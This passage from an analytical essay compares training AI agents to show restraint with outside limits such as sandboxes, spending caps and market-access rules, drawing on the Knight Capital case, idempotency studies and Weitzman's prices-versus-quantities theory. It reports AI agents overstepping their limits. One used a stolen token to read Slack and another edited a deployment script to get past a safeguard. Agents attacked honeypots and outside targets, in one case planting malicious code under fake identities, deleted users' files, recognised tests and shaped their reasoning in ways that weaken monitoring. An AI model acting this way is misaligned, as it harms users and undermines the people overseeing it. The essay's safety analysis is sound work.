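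These are small models, and larger ones may well generalize better. Still, anyone who measures trained restraint only on familiar tools could miss this problem. Violations on the familiar tools fell from 94 to none, but the same training made the agent less careful in the shop than before.

### Restraint without a written rule

The evidence from GPT-6 Astra is more encouraging. After a security incident involving its earlier models and the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test around very hard cybersecurity exercises, in which the agent has to break into an assigned target and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI also hid a second copy of the string, known as a honeypot, in the surrounding infrastructure, where it was much easier to reach but outside the assignment.

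Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had trained Astra against cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, but not on honeypots of this kind. The case for training depends on restraint carrying over to new tasks in this way, which it did not do in the small shopping agents.

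OpenAI built two more tests after it finished training Astra. The first checks whether an agent accepts a second model's refusal to let it run a command. Sol retried the command or found a way around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra in none. In the second, the agent meets an obstacle in its working environment, such as a message that it lacks access to a file. Sol tried to get around the obstacle in 64% of runs, and Astra still did so in 19%. Most of these cases had low stakes. Astra also caused fewer unwanted outcomes than earlier models in simulated workplaces.

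OpenAI's largest test used 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Both models were given each conversation up to its last turn and produced that turn again, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring system graded the results from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 and Sol received 73, and neither received any at grade 4. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such tests.

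GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model from the same generation, also improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, with 42 severe flags against 66 on a slightly smaller set of tasks. But OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra more often than its predecessor for searching for passwords and other credentials.

The remaining cases are examples of actions that a learned tendency can fail to prevent. One user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as if it were the service. Another user wanted an emergency change deployed from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. In both cases Astra was trying to do what the user had asked.

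A rate of 34 in 54,218 is about one severe flag per 1,600 tasks, or roughly 600 in a million similar tasks. OpenAI warns against using the figures to predict behavior outside the company, but they illustrate why halving a small rate may not be enough. Training makes a harmful action less likely but doesn't rule it out. The users who lost files to GPT-5.6 in July 2026 with the sandbox off had little protection besides the model's training.

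Defenders of training can reply that limits leave gaps too. An agent debugging a service probably needs to read the service's settings, and a sandbox that hides them may make the task impossible. Once the agent can see a token in those settings, its own judgment may be the only thing that keeps it from using the token for something else. Every limit loose enough to permit useful work also permits some harmful actions, and a better-trained agent does less damage within those limits.

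### One model, different scores

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra through a simulation much like the honeypot exercises. The agent again had a hard cybersecurity problem to solve, but this time internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some of these, it invented identities and made useful contributions to a software project so that the project's developers would later accept malicious code.

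That is a rate of 12% for a model that scored zero in OpenAI's honeypot test. Both tests measure whether an agent with a very hard problem will attack something it shouldn't, but they differ in the details, and either one alone would be a misleading measure of Astra's restraint. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra's training evidently made it responsive to a written rule, but didn't reliably make it show the same restraint without one.

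The institute also looked at Astra's reasoning, the text the model produces before it acts. In runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, the reasoning always covered what was in scope, but Astra often went ahead anyway. It frequently tried to ask the user for permission. In 27% of cases it proceeded although the only replies were automated messages, sometimes after identifying them as automated in its reasoning.

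### When the agent recognizes a test

A test of restraint is informative only if the agent would behave the same way outside the test. Language models can often detect that a situation is artificial, and signs of this sometimes appear in their reasoning. In the simulation with 54,218 tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. In the original conversations, which were real work, the rate was 0.76%.

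The rate was much higher in tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models. Astra's rate was 41% at a high reasoning setting and 51% at its maximum, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognized the test and Apollo had only three days for its work.

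An agent that recognizes a test might behave better because it expects someone to check, which would make it look more restrained than it is. It might also behave worse because it has concluded that nothing it does is real. The UK institute's results could be an example of this, since Astra's reasoning often considered that the environment might be a simulation. The institute is still investigating whether this affected Astra's actions. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then attacked them. An agent that holds back only when it believes the consequences are real is therefore dangerous if it can be mistaken about that.

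Trading studies largely avoid this problem because their models don't behave differently just because they are being tested. The models receive prices and other market data in the same form in a test as in the market, and they don't reason about whether the money is real. Test results can still mislead if the future differs from the past.

OpenAI defends its own simulation with two results. When it left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. OpenAI also asked a model to pick the real run from pairs containing one real run and one simulated with Astra. The model picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were impossible to tell apart, so the simulation was fairly realistic.

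The models' reasoning offers some reassurance that Astra's perfect score on the honeypot test didn't come simply from recognizing a trap. Astra's thoughts about being tested were mostly about whether the assigned problem was deliberately impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning also discussed how the honeypot worked, and that model attacked it more than half the time.

Both arguments depend on the model's reasoning being a good record of what influences it, and Astra's reasoning is a poorer record than its predecessor's. It is usually shorter and contains less evidence of misbehavior, and Astra can control it better. When OpenAI asked for reasoning in an unusual form, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 61% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra can recognize a test without writing that down, excluding the cases where it did won't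 solve the problem.

The same weakness affects the count of severe flags, because OpenAI's monitor reads the reasoning as well as the actions. Some of the drop from 73 to 34 could be due to misbehavior that the monitor missed. This is less likely for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI found a monitor can usually catch from the actions alone, than for subtle misbehavior such as deliberately doing poor work, where the actions look like honest mistakes. OpenAI writes that it will not let its ability to monitor its models fall below a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that their alignment carries over to new situations.

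## The case for limits imposed from outside

A sandbox works even if no one understands the model inside it. A command to delete files outside the permitted folder fails regardless of what the agent learned in training or whether it treats the files as real.

People can also check an imposed limit by reading it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes some of the settings the company uses for its own coding agents. One line permits only two sandbox modes, one for reading files and one for writing inside the workspace, so an employee can see that full access is not allowed. Nobody can read a network's parameters that way, so OpenAI had to simulate 54,218 tasks to estimate how often GPT-6 Astra oversteps.

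Limits are also easy to change. If an agent can write to too many folders, an administrator can fix that by deleting a line. Changing a learned habit takes further training, then testing to check whether something else got worse. For example, when Kovalenko and Redchych taught a small model to decline requests, it began asking for confirmation less often. The same sandbox also works for the next model, whose habits may be different.

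Finally, a cap limits how large a loss can be, while training only makes losses less frequent. An agent that can spend at most $200 a day can't lose $10,000 in a day, even if nobody has measured how often it makes mistakes.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

Financial regulators have reached a similar conclusion about trading software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they are trading their own money or customers are trading through their connection.

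The rule requires the broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for itself. The broker's systems must stop orders that would exceed those thresholds, orders with a mistaken price or size, and orders that look like duplicates, all before they trade. The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

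The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial checks. A hedge fund that sends orders through a broker therefore can't raise its own limit, even if it wrote the trading software and understands it much better than the broker does.

The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 and is more specific. Trading firms must block orders outside set price ranges, orders of unusually large value or volume, and excessive numbers of messages to an exchange. They also need a throttle that automatically shuts the system off after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access must pass their orders through its own checks, and only the broker may change the limits.

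These checks apply to the order, regardless of how the strategy produced it. A neural network trained with a turnover penalty is subject to the same maximum order size as a three-line formula.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares when its software went wrong on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

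The fault was in the program that sent customers' orders to exchanges, splitting them into smaller orders where necessary. When Knight installed new code in late July, a technician missed one of the program's eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The switch started the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it started the old function. That function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the rest.

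While processing 212 small customer orders, the old function sent millions of orders to the market and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run the old function too. After 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reported that the loss had pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

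In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

A cost term in a trading model could not have prevented this. Such a term affects which trades a policy chooses, and the 212 trades that customers chose were harmless. The fault arose later, in software that carried out decisions and did not compare a trade's cost with its benefit. If a cost-aware model had been sending the orders, its turnover formula would have counted only the small trades it had chosen. A check that compared the shares leaving the program with the shares customers had ordered would have caught the error on the first order.

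Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Employees had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second, so a working limit would have cut the disaster short almost immediately.

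### Sandboxes and spending caps

A program can change a file only by calling the operating system, which either makes the change or blocks it. Codex's sandbox adds restrictions at this point, using features built into the operating system (Seatbelt on macOS, seccomp and Landlock on Linux). The restrictions also cover any program the agent starts, so a script can't delete a file that the agent couldn't. In the cloud, Codex runs in what OpenAI calls "effectively its own computer", separate from the user's machine.

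Limits on network access make it harder for malicious instructions to reach the agent and for private data to leave. Users of the cloud version can set a list of allowed sites for each project. For its own staff, OpenAI allows the sites it expects agents to need, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

A file sandbox does not protect a calendar or customer database that the agent reaches through a separate tool. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a toolmaker label a tool as destructive. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval before it uses a tool with this label, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. But this limit depends on toolmakers labeling their tools accurately. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that the protocol treats these labels as advisory, and they cite a survey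 of 98,291 tools in which the labels were common but too coarse to describe what a call does.

A spending cap is simpler. A program between the agent and the payment service keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would take the total over the cap. The main difficulty is deciding when to count a payment. Suppose the cap is $200 and an agent sends three payments of $150 at almost the same moment. If the program counts only completed payments, the total is still zero when it checks each one, and the agent spends $450. The program has to reserve the money when it approves each payment. The SEC found the same kind of gap at Knight, where the position limits of some trading groups did not count outstanding orders.

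### Making a repeated action harmless

An agent often can't tell whether an action worked. Suppose it submits a payment and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, or the payment may have gone through and only the confirmation been lost. Trying again could charge the customer twice, while giving up could leave the payment unmade.

Many payment services solve this with an idempotency key, a label attached to the request. If a second request has the same key, the service returns the result of the first instead of taking another payment. In effect, the service enforces a cap of one payment per key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes how software can compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time, so that a repeated request has the same key as the original but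 a payment for another customer does not.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how much these keys help. Agents carried out office tasks with six simulated services, such as billing, email and software deployment, while the test environment lost confirmations, delayed requests or delivered them twice. A log recorded every action that took effect. The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs.

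When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. They checked whether it had worked before trying again. But when the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and these models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a successful request twice, the rate was 74%. No error message appeared in that case, so the agents had no reason to check.

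For delayed requests, Li proved that no amount of checking solves the problem unless the agent knows how long a request can take. A payment request might have been lost, or it might go through in ten minutes, and for those ten minutes the agent can't tell which. An agent that tries again after five minutes does the right thing if the request was lost but pays twice if it was only delayed, while one that never tries again fails to pay if the request was lost. Better training can't remove this dilemma, because the information the agent needs doesn't exist yet.

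Li then added support for keys to every service that could create duplicates and changed nothing else. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs with a fault, although nobody had told them to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The table gives the rates for particular faults, averaged over four models. The last column gives the rates when a separate program attached keys automatically and checked the results of uncertain actions.

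| What went wrong | Keys on a few services | Keys on every service | Keys on every service, attached automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Error reported, but the action worked | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Action took effect late | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Batch only half finished | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. There were no duplicates when a delayed request and its repeat had the same key.

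Waiting before checking was a poor substitute for attaching keys automatically. When requests always took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes worked in 99% of runs. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour worked in only 84%, and a task took 50 minutes on average. With keys attached automatically, agents succeeded in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half.

These percentages come from runs in which Li deliberately caused faults, so duplicates are surely much rarer in ordinary use. But they may be harder to notice than other mistakes, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

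### The file deletions of July 2026

OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models generally available on July 9, 2026. The next day, the investor Matt Shumer reported that the largest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a secondary agent cleaning up after a task mistakenly ran a permanent deletion command on Shumer's home folder. Shumer stopped it partway through.

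*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes two similar complaints. Bruno Lemos, a developer in Brazil, said the model had damaged a live database, and a screenshot showed the model's statement that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Another developer, Joey Kudish, said Sol completed a task correctly and then began an unrequested cleanup. Kudish recovered the files from backups.

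Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox or auto-review. Auto-review is a feature in which a separate agent checks risky actions.

The typical error involved HOME, a variable that stores the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to make HOME point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. If the change hasn't taken effect, a command to delete whatever HOME points to deletes the user's own files. This explanation fits Shumer's case, but it doesn't obviously account for Lemos's database.

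OpenAI had seen warning signs before the general release. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published two weeks earlier, reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates were low. GPT-5.6 also scored slightly lower at leaving users' changes alone. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful with users' files, but it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them so that it could work more independently. Ticong also recounts a case from OpenAI's internal tests in which a user had approved the deletion of three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking.

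OpenAI responded with both outside limits and changes to the model's instructions and training. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the company said in July it would revise the instructions and steer more users towards safer settings. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that by August it had told Codex not to reuse variables such as HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on dangerous deletions and added more safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that deletion commands now verify their target first and that users can no longer enter full-access mode by accident.

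There is no public figure for deletions per user or per session. The number of reports is a poor guide because some people who lost files probably never told OpenAI. Most cases happened without a sandbox, but we can't tell from this how much the sandbox helps unless we know how many people used each mode. The better evidence is how the sandbox works. Inside it, a command to delete the home folder can erase the project but not the rest of the user's files.

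Other models have made similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reported that Anthropic's model had mistaken a home folder for a temporary backup. After OpenAI's August fixes, a Codex user complained in lasertiger's *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that GPT-6 Sol had caused more than $10,000 of damage. This is one person's account, but it is a reason not to assume the fixes ended the problem.

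### Limits that miss the mistake

A sandbox could have saved most of Shumer's files, but it doesn't distinguish wanted deletions from unwanted ones. If an agent may delete old test results in the project folder, it may also delete the only copy of a week's work stored there. The designer can require approval for every deletion, but then the user has to judge each one, and someone who approves dozens of harmless requests a day may not read the next one carefully.

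Someone also has to write the limit before the mistake happens. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible but didn't ask whether other systems might send mistaken orders for other reasons. The SEC criticized Knight for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". An instruction not to reuse the HOME variable could be just as narrow.

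This objection has less force against a cap on the total result. Knight didn't have to foresee a forgotten server to limit its total position, because such a limit works whatever causes the orders. Similarly, a spending cap stops mistaken, fraudulent and duplicate purchases once total spending reaches the cap. Such caps are harder to design for file edits, where no single number measures harm well.

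### Who can switch a limit off

Limits also get in the way of ordinary work, and some users turn them off. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* reports that a user switched to full-access mode because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. The agent later deleted about 240 GB of data. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) acknowledges that, until OpenAI introduced auto-review, Codex users had to choose between frequent requests for approval and a mode that "removes friction at the expense of oversight".

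The market access rule deals with this by giving control of the checks to the broker, who is not the one in a hurry to trade. An individual Codex user, by contrast, can turn off the sandbox that inconveniences them. Companies can come closer to the broker's arrangement, since Codex lets an administrator set restrictions for employees, but at home nobody else can stop the user from turning the sandbox off. The user also bears most of the loss if files disappear, so the freedom to take that risk is easier to defend than it would be for a broker whose errors move prices for everyone.

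A strict limit can provide less protection than a looser one that people are willing to keep. If a sandbox prevents an agent from creating an ordinary file, fixing that may improve safety more than adding another restriction.

### When the limit itself fails

Outside limits are usually software, which can have bugs. Vulners' *CVE-2025-59532 Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* describes one in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 of Codex's command-line program. The sandbox should have allowed edits only in the folder where the user had started the session. Because of the bug, the operating system could instead enforce the boundary around a folder that the model had chosen, even one outside the user's project.

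More serious failures have happened too. In July 2026, a test environment at OpenAI failed to contain the models inside it.

Limits are easier to test than learned habits, at least for the cases a tester thinks of. A broker can submit an order just above the maximum and check that its system rejects it, and a developer can tell a sandboxed program to write outside its folder. If the write succeeds even once, the sandbox has a fault, and fixing it protects every model that uses that sandbox. But a capable agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task may find a route that nobody has tested.

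## When a penalty and a limit produce different behaviour

A charge for trading and a cap on trading can produce the same portfolio one day and very different portfolios the next. In the earlier example of a single risky fund, the best weight was 0.30 without costs, and a charge of 0.01 per unit created a no-trade band from 0.25 to 0.35. Suppose the designer now replaces the charge with a cap that lets the model change the fund's weight by at most 0.05 per period.

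| Weight before trading | New weight with the charge | New weight with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Moving from 0.27 to 0.30 would raise the score by 0.00009 before the charge of 0.0003, so the charged model stays at 0.27. The capped model moves to 0.30, because the trade is below the 0.05 cap and carries no charge. From 0.10, the charged model buys up to 0.25 in one trade, while the capped model can only reach 0.15.

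A limit therefore cuts large changes, while a penalty removes changes that gain little per unit traded, whatever their size. In this example those are the small changes, because the gain from buying shrinks as the weight approaches 0.30.

A cap per period also limits only the pace of change, not the total. Starting from 0.10, the capped model reaches 0.30 after four periods, having bought 0.20 in total, while the penalised model stops at 0.25 and buys 0.15. The portfolio method in *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) has two caps of this kind, one on how much of the whole portfolio a single trade may change and one on how much of any position it may change. A coding agent's changes can add up in the same way, since an agent that may alter twenty files per task can alter two hundred over ten tasks.

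### Shadow prices

The charge and the cap agree from 0.20 because the charge exactly cancels the gain from going past the cap. At 0.25, where the cap stops the model, buying slightly more of the fund would still add 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01 per unit to the score, which equals the charge. A charge that produces the same choice as a cap is called the cap's shadow price.

The match depends on the problem being convex, which here means that each extra unit bought adds less than the one before and that the permitted trades form an unbroken range. Once a charge cancels the gain from the next unit, no larger trade can be worthwhile. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the general result that a designer who knows the shadow price of every limit in a convex problem can replace the limits with charges, and the best choice under the limits will also be a best choice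 under the charges.

But the cap's shadow price depends on the starting position and the forecast. Starting from 0.10, the cap stops the model at 0.15, where the next unit would still add 0.03, so the shadow price is 0.03. Starting from 0.27, the cap has no effect and its shadow price is zero. If the expected return rises from 6% to 8%, the shadow price starting from 0.20 rises from 0.01 to 0.03. Under a fixed charge of 0.01, the same change in forecast increases the trade from 0.05 to 0.15.

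A designer who wanted a penalty to produce the same trades as the limit would therefore have to recalculate it for every starting weight and every forecast. That usually means solving the problem with the limit first, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

### Charging only for the excess

A fixed weight can work like a cap if it applies only to the part of a trade beyond the cap. Suppose the penalty is zero on the first 0.05 traded and 0.03 per unit after that. A model at 0.27 trades freely. A model at 0.10 or 0.20 stops at the cap, because trading further would gain no more than the penalty. If the weight were only 0.01, a model at 0.10 would continue to 0.25, trading three times the permitted amount. A weight that is too high does no harm in this design, so the designer only needs one at least as large as any shadow price that will come up.

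Boyd and colleagues soften limits on risk, borrowing and turnover by replacing each with a penalty that applies only when the limit is exceeded. They first solve the problem with hard limits, then use the resulting shadow prices as starting weights for the penalties. With those weights, the solution still keeps to every original limit. If conditions change so much that keeping a limit would greatly worsen the objective, the model can exceed it, and the portfolio manager receives a report. The upper half of Khubiyev and colleagues' band penalty has the same shape, staying at zero until average turnover passes a ceiling.

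*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) notes that a penalty proportional to the excess can enforce a limit exactly at a finite weight, while a penalty on the squared excess generally does so only as the weight grows without bound. In the trading example, a weight of 1 on the squared excess lets a model at 0.10 go to 0.164 instead of stopping at 0.15, and a weight of 10 still lets it go to 0.1515. The model overshoots because a squared penalty, like a quadratic trading cost, is close to zero when the excess is small.

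That may not matter much in practice. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) argues that squared penalties can work well at moderate weights when the true shadow prices are small. This fits the example, where the overshoot is proportional to the shadow price and is only a third as large from 0.20 as from 0.10.

### Weitzman's criterion

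In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a planner should control something like pollution by charging for it or by fixing the amount. If the planner knows all the costs and benefits, the choice makes no difference, because every amount has a matching price. But planners usually have to decide before they know what it will cost firms to reduce pollution. A fixed charge then sets how much firms will pay for the last unit of reduction but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a fixed amount leaves the cost uncertain.

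Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a charge over a fixed amount is

Δ = σ² × (C″ + B″) / (2 × C″²)

σ² is the variance of the planner's error about the cost of one more unit of reduction. C″ is how fast that cost rises as firms reduce more, and B″, a negative number, is how fast the benefit of one more unit falls. The charge is better when Δ is positive. A fixed amount is better when Δ is negative, which happens exactly when the benefits curve more sharply than the costs.

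Suppose C″ is 1 and the planner's error is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With a charge, firms reduce pollution by one unit less than planned when reduction is more expensive than expected, and by one unit more when it is cheaper. This saves 0.5 in costs on average. If B″ is −0.5, the variation in pollution reduces benefits by 0.25, so the charge is better than a fixed amount by 0.25. If B″ is −3, the variation reduces benefits by 1.5, and the fixed amount is better by 1.

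Weitzman's most extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. A planner who only offered a price for flights couldn't know how many planes would come, and too few would be a disaster.

Weitzman's reasoning can be applied to an AI agent by treating the changes it refrains from making as the quantity to regulate. Refraining lowers task reward but avoids harm. A designer who sets a penalty weight in advance doesn't know how useful a change will be in each situation. If every change does about the same harm, the reasoning favors a penalty, because the agent can then make more changes where they are more useful. Trading fees fit this case fairly well. If the harm rises steeply past some point, such as the number of requests that overloads a shared server, the reasoning favors a limit.

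Two of Weitzman's refinements also favor caps for AI agents. First, a fixed amount gains an advantage when restraint forgoes the most benefit in the same cases where it prevents the most harm. An agent repairing a failed service has a lot to gain from skipping a review, but a mistake on the live system could do great damage. Second, uncertainty about how strongly firms will respond to a charge favors a fixed amount. An agent that has learned its penalty imperfectly adds this kind of uncertainty.

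*Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026), which reuses the title of the older paper, studies a regulator who knows the average harm per unit but not who causes it. The regulator can use any schedule of charges and judges each by its worst case. For something harmful, the best policy is a simple cap. If the regulator also knows whether the keenest consumers tend to cause more or less harm, the best policy can become a uniform tax. A designer is in a similar position when they know roughly how much damage the average file edit does but not which edits do it.

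A cap still leaves uncertainty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Weitzman's logic to proposals for slowing AI development. A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe leaves the length of the delay uncertain, whereas reserving fixed shares of computing power for safety research sets the dates but leaves the risk uncertain. In Gan's scenario, the unprotected risk from the final model is about 57 times the ceiling. Even if all computing power went into safety research, reducing the risk to the ceiling would take at least 17 months at the assumed productivity. If the research were half as productive, it would take over 34 months, but a deadline meant to protect the lead over a rival allows only 30.

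A planner can also combine the two methods. Weitzman (2018) points out in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that a well-chosen charge with a floor and ceiling on the quantity can't do worse than a charge or a fixed quantity alone, because both are special cases of the combination.

### Rare but severe harm

Suppose an action earns 1 point of reward but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss that the designer rates at 500 points. The expected loss is 0.5 points, so the action gains 0.5 points on average, and an agent with an accurate penalty will take it every time. In 10,000 uses it will cause about ten of these losses.

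The agent hasn't malfunctioned, and if 500 is the right rating for the loss, it chose correctly, since it gained 10,000 points and lost about 5,000. But that depends on the rating and the probability of the loss, which are both hard to know. If the loss should have been rated at 1,500, each use does more harm than good on average. And if the agent has to learn the risk from experience, there is a 37% chance that the loss never happens in 1,000 practice runs. The agent would then learn to treat the action as harmless, and a higher penalty weight wouldn't help, because there would be no losses to multiply.

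As the rating rises past 1,000, the agent also switches from always taking the action to never taking it. No rating reliably produces a compromise such as one expected loss in 10,000 opportunities. A cap of 1,000 uses would, but the loss could still happen on the first use. To rule the loss out, someone has to prohibit the action or limit the damage it can do, for example by keeping a backup the agent can't delete. A prohibition gives up all 10,000 points, so a backup is better where one is possible.

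### When changes come in large steps

The trading model can buy any fraction of a fund, but a coding agent often has to choose between a few distinct plans. Suppose it can leave a program alone, repair it by changing 10 files, or rewrite it by changing 30. The rewrite earns by far the most reward.

| Plan | Files changed | Reward | After a charge of 0.3 per file | After a charge of 0.4 | After a charge of 0.5 |
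|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair | 10 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Rewrite | 30 | 12 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

A cap of 12 files makes the repair the agent's best plan, but no penalty per file does. The agent rewrites the program if the penalty is below 0.4 and does nothing if it is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, the repair is still worse than either of those options. The problem is no longer convex, because later files add more reward than earlier ones.

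Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in a smooth problem. They minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with a cap ε on sin x. The solution is the x at which sin x equals ε. If the designer replaces the cap with a penalty and minimizes cos x + c sin x, the solution is always at one end of the range, π/2 when c is below 1 and 0 when c is above 1. The capped solution still has a shadow price, which is 0.58 for a cap of 0.5. Setting c to that value gives x = π/2, where sin x is twice the cap.

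They conclude that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. As an example of an alternative, they specify the required level and let training adjust the penalty's weight, much as Overman and Bayati's method adjusts it while an agent runs.

In one test, a classifier had to give one category an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried twenty fixed penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. They then let the weight adjust during training and used the same twenty numbers as the step size, which controls how fast the weight changes. Fifteen worked. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable fixed weight between 1 and 2.15, so the result shows that adjustable weights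 are more convenient, not that fixed weights can't work. They are much more convenient when each attempt is a full training run. When the task was to remove half of a network's parameters, finding a good fixed weight took seven runs.

Supporters of outside limits also argue that limits make accountability easier. A statement such as "the agent alters at most twenty files" is either true or false, and anyone who relaxes the limit has to change the number openly. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

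The paper also considers several objections. A penalty may be the better choice for a mere preference, such as a client's wish for less trading. Adjustable weights can oscillate instead of settling. A network that meets a requirement on its training data may violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply, correctly, that penalties don't solve this last problem either, so neither method can guarantee how the network behaves in use. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, which cites their argument, demonstrates a related failure in which a network incurred no penalty at the points where training checked a requirement but still violated it between them.

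### Limits on an average

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping other quantities, such as the number of files changed, within limits. Usually the limits apply to expected totals. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that in this case penalties and constraints lead to the same set of best trade-offs, even though the problem isn't convex in the policy. The proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets every limit with room to spare. For neural networks the equivalence is approximate, and the error shrinks as the network becomes better able to represent any policy.

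This is consistent with the example with three plans, because a policy may also choose at random. If the agent rewrites the program with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves it alone, it changes 12 files on average and earns 4.8 points, more than the 3 points for the repair. Mixing plans makes averages between those of the individual plans possible. At a charge of 0.4 per file, this mixture scores as well as any other policy, so the cap has a shadow price again.

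The equivalence depends on what the cap applies to. The random policy meets an average cap of 12 files by changing 30 files in two runs out of five and none in the other three. The untouched files in those three runs don't help a user whose program the agent has just rewritten. Similarly, in the rare-loss case, a limit of one expected loss per 1,000 uses would permit the risky action every time. A constraint on an average therefore doesn't protect against individual disasters.

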